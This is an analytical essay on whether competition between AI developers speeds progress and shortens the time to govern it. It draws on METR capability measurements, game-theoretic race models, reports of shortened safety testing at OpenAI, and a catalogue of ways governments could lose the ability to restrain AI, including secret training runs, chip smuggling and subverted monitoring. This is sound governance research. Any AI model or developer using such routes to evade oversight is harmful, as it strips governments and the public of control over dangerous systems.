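# Whether an accelerating AI race shortens the time in which its outcome can be influenced

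## What is meant by a race and by a window of influence

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, a competition commentators usually call the AI race. Many of them worry that the race is speeding up, leaving less time for anyone to influence its outcome. Officials, researchers and campaigners all make some version of this claim, and some conclude that the companies should slow down.

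The most official version is the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), issued in July 2026 by a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up the year before. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time it exists it may be too late to decide. It also warns that mistakes with AI are not always reversible. It sounds fairly hopeful about the window itself, stating that although countries' rules conflict, "the window to establish shared evidence standards and coordinate global oversight remains open". That sentence gives no deadline for either task. The news coverage was gloomier. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, an article for the UN's own news service, reported that the window might not stay open for long, and the headline of The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science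 panel* (2026) described it as already closing.

Others put it more strongly. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank concerned with European policy, concludes that the window is "rapidly narrowing". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on new evidence from inside one AI company, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote, "We are running out of time." These people may not all be talking about the same thing, because the quoted phrases don't specify who is running out of time or what they need the time to do.

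### Who is racing, and how fast

Developers or states are in a race when each fears the consequences of a rival reaching advanced AI first and adjusts how fast and how carefully it works in response. "Advanced AI" has no agreed threshold, but most people who warn of a race mean systems that match or surpass human experts in nearly every field.

The race has few competitors. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead it, and China is the main rival country. According to the UN panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms built 91% of these models. The five largest American cloud and data-centre companies were on course to invest about $770 billion in 2026, roughly five times what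 they spent in 2023.

Concentration and spending do not prove a race in the sense just defined, since companies can compete hard without fearing what happens if they lose. Anthropic's handling of an outside assessment is slightly stronger evidence. Between August and October 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. So at least one company considers its rivals' speed when deciding what outsiders may know. But ordinary trade secrecy would look much the same, and the redactions do not show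 whether Anthropic also works faster or less carefully because of its rivals. They do, however, worsen the UN panel's evidence dilemma by keeping informative evidence from outsiders.

Acceleration means that the rate of progress is rising, which is a stronger claim than that progress is fast. Progress is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human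 time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. It also does not have an even chance of success on every such task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

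If the horizon doubled at a steady rate, progress would be exponential but not accelerating in this sense, which requires the doubling time to shrink. The UN panel reproduced figures that show it shrinking, from 6.6 months to 4.6 months from October 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months by November 2026. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. It was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. The ratio between those two figures is only a rough guide because they come from different tasks, as METR's older set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

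The growth rate of these time horizons looks more reliable than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the benchmark figures with data that OpenAI and Google have published on the length of task their models manage in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, which casts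 doubt on the growth rate as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests a likely reason for at least part of the gap. The speed-up that its researchers found is mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models against that check. The acceleration is well established for this kind of work but much less certain for messier work, which is a large part of building AI.

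### AI that helps to build AI

People expect the acceleration to continue partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. The UN panel noted reports that AI already writes 75% of developers' new code, but writing code is only part of research, and the share does not measure how much faster the research goes.

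*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's work at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The estimated pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

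If the doubling is real, the help behind it must be larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on the quality of the algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. Suppose the two matter equally:

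progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as it did before, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. Cotra's figure is close to theirs, but it depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour had a weight of only one third, the same reasoning would require eight to 27 times as much of it.

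Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers of the assessment tended to merge. The first is that AI may soon fully automate AI research, and the second is that progress may then keep accelerating even without more computing power. Davidson became much more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that acceleration would sustain itself, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold researchers back. Early automation shortens the time left to influence the outcome. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean a period in which the technology changes faster than any parliament or standards body can meet.

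### Which outcome, and whose influence

"The outcome of the race" can mean whether anyone builds advanced AI, when they build it, or how they build it, including who controls the systems, what safeguards they have, and what rules apply. An actor can have much more influence over one of these than over another. A small country cannot prevent advanced AI and can hardly change when it arrives, but it can decide whether its hospitals use a system that has not been independently tested.

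People who warn of a closing window disagree about what can still be influenced. CFG treats large-scale disruption from AI as settled and says the open questions are who, how and where. Mowshowitz thinks it is still undecided whether AI systems capable of this will even be built, since the companies could stop or others could stop them. Both say time is short, but they would use it differently. The inevitability thesis, the claim that someone will build advanced AI whatever any particular actor does, counts against Mowshowitz's hope that development could be stopped but does not affect CFG's questions.

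Influence also has to be measured against a baseline, which is what would have happened without the action. The action's counterfactual effect is the difference between that baseline and what happens when the action is taken. Suppose a ministry founds an institute to test AI models, and another ministry would have founded the same institute a year later. The first ministry's counterfactual effect is one extra year of testing, not everything the institute ever does. In a fast-moving field, that year may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what happens during it.

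The window of influence is the period in which a given actor can still change a given outcome without more effort or loss than the actor can bear. There is no single window, because the actor, the outcome and what the actor can bear all vary. Developers currently have the widest windows because, as the UN panel observes, private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The panel also cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. For them, the window on international rules has not yet opened, so it would be odd to describe it as closing.

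A window of influence depends as much on the option as on the actor. It closes at a point of no return, after which recovering the option is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Some windows close suddenly, as when a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. While the company offers the model only through its own servers, it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. After publication, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and by the panel's assessment the company has almost no means left of preventing misuse. Other windows close gradually. A legislature can amend an outdated law, but each year of delay gives more firms a reason to defend it. Some windows may also open late. CFG suspects that serious international cooperation could become possible only after an incident grave enough to force leaders into it.

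### Months, decisions and effects

Even for one actor and one option, "the window is shrinking" can describe three quantities: the length of the window in months, the number of decisions that fit into it, and the effect of each decision. Roughly,

total influence = (length ÷ time per decision) × average effect of a decision

A shorter window with fewer decisions can still give an institution more influence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an institute advises developers on which tests a model must pass before release. If AI development is slow, the institute's window lasts 24 months and developers consult it every three months, so it advises on eight decisions. Each is worth one unit of influence, for a total of eight. If development is fast, the window lasts only ten months, but developers release a model every two months, so the institute advises on five decisions. Each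 is worth two units because the models are more capable and more people depend on them, so the total is ten.

The example assumes an institute that can keep up, which many public bodies cannot. CFG points out that the European Union needed over three years to pass its AI Act. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon doubles ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. A body that needs three years for one decision can't make any in a ten-month window, however important that decision would have been. A shorter window hurts slow actors most, and they include most of those with democratic authority. A larger effect per decision isn't good in itself either, since it applies equally to bad decisions.

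### The argument in four premises

UN News (2026) reported what UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of the panel's report: governments and citizens lose influence over the result as AI moves ahead without common rules, so governments should not wait. This moves quickly from a fact about speed to advice about timing. Written out in full, the reasoning needs more steps:

1. Racing speeds up AI progress and reduces the care that developers take.
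2. Faster progress removes options for shaping the outcome.
3. Some actors' choices can still change the outcome.
4. Early work lasts, so that later events do not undo it.

Therefore, anyone who wants to influence the outcome should act early.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. Faster progress might remove few options that matter, or it might create new ones. CFG itself suggests that AI could help build defences, for example by detecting threats automatically. The options might also be disappearing, but only a few company executives might ever have had them, in which case the advice to act early is sound for those executives but useless to everyone else.

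The claim that early work lasts is particularly open to doubt, because the speed that makes acting urgent also makes early work go out of date. CFG warns that accelerating progress could make governance frameworks obsolete within months. In the same essay, it worries that the EU's efforts may be premature and could lock institutions into a course that does not fit how AI develops. Some rules could become obsolete too soon, while others could last for decades despite being wrong. The conclusion therefore requires early work to be good as well as durable, but early actors know less, which is the evidence dilemma.

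Unlike the other claims, the claim about racing can be false without undermining the case for acting early, provided that progress is fast for some other reason. But there would then be no case for reducing the rivalry to gain time. This is a real possibility, because METR has tentatively found that help from AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and the tools would still be there without the rivals. A company without rivals might use them less intensively, though, and spend more of the time they save on testing.

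## Why competitors speed up and take less care

The first premise is that racing makes developers both faster and less careful. Theorists have studied the second effect for longer, and much of their work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, where s is the safety level of the winning team alone.

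A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let d be the leader's advantage in capability. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it has to make up the gap by skimping, so its own safety must be just below s − d, and that is also what winning is worth to it. The follower therefore prefers to win if

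s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to cut safety and overtake it. It therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The follower could then win only by dropping its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Accepting defeat is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by trying to win. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader has to drop its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top two of any number of teams.

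Neither team is reckless here, and both would do better under an agreement. If the leader took complete precautions and the follower let it win, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then break the agreement, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and get a payoff of almost 0.8. The leader knows this, so it cuts its precautions in advance.

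More teams usually increase the danger, because if capabilities are assigned at random, the best two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field. With μ and e both set to 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of two thirds for two teams and five sixths for five. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the figures fall to one half and four fifths, because a leader can't react to a close rival it doesn't know about. Extra teams reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. Only weak teams then skimp, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

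How much a team gains by skimping on safety depends on μ, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as how hard the AI is to build relative to how hard it is to make safe. If the AI is very hard to build and fairly easy to make safe, a team gains little by skimping and the race is mild. Nobody knows whether this is true of advanced AI.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a better score only raises a state's chance of winning. This largely reverses the result about information. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. If luck matters a good deal, the first effect is larger, and a race in which everyone's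 capabilities are public is safer than one in which each state knows only its own. Secrecy is safer only when a small lead nearly decides the race.

A large lead may also be less reassuring than the 2013 formula from Armstrong and colleagues suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models competing states. In its model, a very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, the risk is highest when competitors are level. The results seem to differ because only the winner can cause harm in the 2013 model, whereas in the other the laggard also endangers everyone by cutting corners.

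The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Executives who warn of disaster while building the technology could therefore be sincere, though the model can't rule out that some aren't.

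Competing firms do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium if that risk is low, and pacing, which means deliberately developing below full speed so that safety can catch up, is the only one if it is high. In between, either can occur. Two firms might therefore race because they think the danger is small, or because each expects the other to race. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide a new capability until they deploy it, since a firm that stops pacing can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

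These models give little information about how many months a race would take. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff. Gan traces the difference to two causes. The larger is that each lab improves its chance of winning the commercial prize by arriving earlier. The other is that each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

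The 18 months, however, are an assumption. Gan takes them from a published scenario, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, and then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to go exactly that fast. The 69 months depend on a rule that would nearly stop capability research. Gan's formula implies that labs would have to cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to about 0.06%. Halving the share to 25% would lengthen the period only to about 22 months, because the labs' total computing power keeps growing. The model explains well why labs might race, but it does not estimate how much time an achievable agreement would gain.

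### How people behave in a laboratory race

Direct tests of these theories are rare. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants, who each chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

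The researchers had registered two predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. They found in a later, exploratory analysis that participants were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. That effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other.

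Participants who imitated a rival's risk-taking behaved like the teams in the 2013 model, which cut their precautions in response to each other. But every participant was in a race, so the experiment doesn't show how careful the same people would have been without an opponent. The setback also affected only the person who had taken the risk. A shared catastrophe might make people more cautious, or less cautious because others would bear part of the harm.

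### Testing times

Among the evidence from companies, OpenAI's safety testing comes closest to showing that competition causes developers to take less care. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to examine its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had shortened the tests to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had also become less thorough. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said this was a time to be more cautious.

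A few days of testing may be too short to find some dangers. Windows Central reports that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. It also repeats a report that OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o in 2024 before its safety team had run the tests.

All the coverage of the o3 tests goes back to one newspaper story about one company, based on anonymous sources. The six months spent testing GPT-4 is also a high baseline, since GPT-4 differed from earlier products much more than most models do. Shorter tests need not be worse if testers have automated the routine parts, though the people who complained of reduced resources evidently didn't think this had happened. Their testimony is good evidence that some staff saw rivalry as the reason for the cuts, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have tested for months if its rivals had been slower, because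 a company with investors and paying customers has other reasons to hurry.

By 2026 the concern had spread to models that the public never sees. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that developers have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at those two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. Neither report establishes that competition is the cause. Researchers may leave safeguards off an internal model simply because they get in the way of research. Anthropic has also shown some restraint, delaying the training of its newest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's Chinese article *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).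 The article also notes that a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead.

### Release intervals

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship models of seven developers. In 2023 they released one every 38 days on average. The gap fell to 29 days in 2024, 14 in 2025 and eight in the first half of 2026. Some of the decline comes from more labs becoming productive, which shortens the gap for the whole industry even if the other labs don't speed up.

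*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Anthropic alone went from a release every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to one every 26 days after that. But *Plotting AI model release cadence*, an analysis from June 2026, found that three other labs were not speeding up. Competitive pressure presumably affected all five companies, so it can't be the whole explanation.

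The extra releases brought more progress overall, rather than just dividing the same progress into smaller steps. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, GPT-4's March 2023 score stood as the record for models without step-by-step reasoning for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Among reasoning models, a new record came every 23 to 56 days between November 2025 and June 2026, for a total gain of 9.4 points. OpenAI set four of those records in a row, so it was often beating its own record.

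Several things could produce this pattern. 新智元 attributes it to AI now helping to build AI. According to Anthropic's figures, the share of its AI research and development that Claude could lead independently rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The June analysis calls release cadence "a proxy, not proof" and lists three alternative explanations: more funding, better management, or simply a decision to release more often. Release dates are also a poor measure of development speed. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's data to estimate that between February and September 2026 the models available to Anthropic's staff were on average about five points ahead of its public models on a capability index. A company can therefore release more often for a while by holding models back for less time.

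Customers also put pressure on developers to release new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the software company Vercel in which most AI traffic went to models less than two months old. If buyers leave that quickly, a developer with an ageing model loses revenue within weeks. This explains frequent releases quite well, but it doesn't show that developers are racing because they fear what a rival would do with advanced AI, the kind of race that worries people most. Ordinary commercial pressure can still shorten testing just as much.

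### What the competitors say

In one week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released or upgraded models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that all of them were iterating faster, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. He attributed this partly to everyone returning from the summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor quoted in the same report, pointed instead to developers' competition for customers' budgets and their need to look at least as fast as their rivals. The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI intensified that competition.

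Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more direct about the effect on safety, calling the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some developers publish safety frameworks that state which safeguards they will apply at each level of capability, and a few of these frameworks contain clauses on responding to rivals' conduct. Executives know their companies' motives better than outsiders do, but blaming competitors is convenient for them, especially when they are asking for rules that would bind those competitors too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without that interest, warning that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

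Governments also cite the race as a reason for haste. The Trump administration rescinded an order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies, and then called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China is not really a race and isn't worth running. Even if that is right, competitors who believe they are in a race could still speed up and take less care. The first nuclear bomb is a precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how uncertainty about Germany's progress pushed the United States to put development ahead of caution, while the physicist Edward Teller was privately urging delay so that scientists could check whether a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later wrote that if it had been clear that Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

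### Duplicated work and secrecy

Rivalry might also slow the field down. Labs that hide their discoveries from each other duplicate much of the work and don't learn from each other's failures. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a small example of this secrecy. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of competing states, describes a bargain that would avoid some of this waste: the leader shares certain discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up one line of technology.

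In Gan's model, sharing all findings slows the whole field. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would stop racing for the prize and slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual publication is slower and more selective, and foreign rivals can read it too, so openness in practice would have a weaker effect. Whether secrecy wastes more effort than rivalry adds depends partly on how much money rivalry attracts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed when they add firms, but some of the hundreds of billions now going into data centres would probably not be spent without a prize to compete for. A single protected lab would duplicate no work but might have far less to spend.

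Secrecy has few safety benefits outside the special cases in the models, and it hides safety findings along with everything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing takes time and money away from safety research, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and leaves the public less able to debate the risks. So the objection about duplicated work casts doubt on the claim that racing speeds up progress, but does little to weaken the claim that it reduces care.

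### The race to the top

Amodei responds to the second claim by arguing that competition can also raise standards. In what Amodei calls the "race to the top", Anthropic develops a safety technique or adopts a responsible practice, and rivals copy it because they want the same employees and customers. The main evidence is Anthropic's own recruitment. Many candidates have joined because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei reports that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

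This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and companies can't easily ignore what they want. But Amodei names no practice or company as an example, and a company that becomes interested in a safeguard may still not adopt it if it delays a release. Recruits can also respond only to what they can see from outside, which excludes most of what happens to unreleased models.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives some theoretical support to part of the argument. It models a developer that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice costs its agency money, and competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the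 safety it provides. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and models only the smaller errors that businesses pay for. Most victims of a catastrophe would be people who never chose the product and can't respond by switching to a competitor.

A responsible company can also make the race more dangerous by joining it. Amodei says that the race to the top works best if the responsible company is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the 2013 model, if the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.7, a new team with 0.8 cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The newcomer's good intentions help only if they lower its enmity, so that it would let another team win safely. In his essay, Amodei supports cooperation with China on safety, but he also insists that "we must not allow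 authoritarian states to build AI first", which is enmity in the model's sense, however well founded.

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy on balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the broader optimism of Amodei's essay, saying it asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. To judge the strategy itself, we would need to know how fast and how careful the other companies would have been without Anthropic, which its recruitment stories can't show.

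The models differ on how much competitors slow down when one company does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed can induce its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and limiting one firm reduces risk much less than applying the same limit to all of them.

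## Which options faster progress closes and which it opens

The second premise is that faster progress removes options for shaping the outcome. An option can disappear because events move too fast for people to use it, or because someone takes an irreversible step. Some options disappear as time passes, however fast AI improves.

### What a delay of 18 months costs

Laws rarely take effect at once. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The time horizon offers a rough way to convert such a delay into progress. If the horizon doubles every T months, a delay of D months multiplies it by

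2^(D/T)

At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The doubling time was around seven months in the original data from March 2025, which METR (2026) has since revised. At that rate, the horizon would grow only about sixfold in 18 months. At the current rate, a law would have to take effect in just over nine months for the horizon to have grown only sixfold by then.

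Public models can now do tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Growth of 32 times would extend that to about five working months, and sixfold growth to about one month. Small errors in the doubling time matter because it is in the exponent. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but an error of up to 10% in either direction would put growth over 18 months anywhere between 23-fold and 47-fold.

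The horizon measures the length of tasks in a test suite, so AI with a horizon 32 times as long is not 32 times as useful or dangerous. METR (2026) explains that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last for months involve other people, so a model with a five-month horizon could not necessarily replace an employee for five months.

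Equal percentage increases in the horizon aren't equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The similar difficulty of these short tasks can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour. But the longest tasks have a different weakness, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

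Progress is also slower on work that requires judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Converting months to doublings is therefore most informative about well-defined technical work. That work includes much of what makes AI cheaper to train, and cheaper training is one way governments could lose control of AI.

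### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed list of options at risk. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours halting frontier AI development, but the paper treats whether governments should ever restrict AI as a separate question. It counts the option to restrain AI as preserved if major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions once they had concluded that the risks were unacceptable.

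Barnett starts from a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would make the limit ineffective, and inspect each other. People could keep using existing models. The paper then describes 15 ways such a plan could become impractical, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

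| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning at the time of use | Training spread over many small sites; failure of restrictions on research | |
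| Dangerous models | Their development; their release; the release of models that can spread by themselves | | |
| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Five pathways are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult and four are reversible. These ratings are Barnett's judgements and not measurements.

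Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could find. Chips spread beyond them when smugglers move them, when manufacturers sell to many small buyers, or when states refuse to cooperate. A government that expects a ban might also stockpile chips. The risk depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. If 1% are untracked, that is 10,000 chips out of a million, but 100,000 out of ten million. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the untracked chips at the larger total could be enough for a large secret training run. Barnett rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also says that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

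Better algorithms weaken the plan even if no chip goes missing. A limit on training works only as long as a dangerous model needs more computing power than the limit allows. Algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between three and 60 a year, according to estimates Barnett cites. The limit then has to come down, and inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. The requirement would fall to 100 chips in just over six years at the slow end of the range, and in about 20 months at the fast end. If an ordinary graphics card were ever enough to train such a model, limits on computing power would no longer work. Governments could restrict further research, but researchers would still know the methods they had already found.

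Once someone has trained a dangerous model, deleting it doesn't solve the problem. Training spreads copies of the model's weights across many chips, and developers save more copies as it runs. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a company that had deleted every copy could not prove this to a rival state. Governments would then have to control the model's use as well as its training. Use is much harder to control because a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

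### Speed and the passage of time

To see which of these pathways depend on speed, suppose that AI research stopped for a year while everything else continued. Hardware would keep spreading as factories delivered more chips. Businesses would adopt existing models and come to depend on them, AI companies could spend their revenue on lobbying, and relations between the United States and China might get worse. But researchers would not find more efficient algorithms, and no company would train a more dangerous model.

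All five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse depend on what researchers discover or build. Faster progress brings these pathways closer, so the second premise is strongest for them. The passage of time drives most of the hardware and political pathways, and Barnett thinks all of these are at least possible to reverse.

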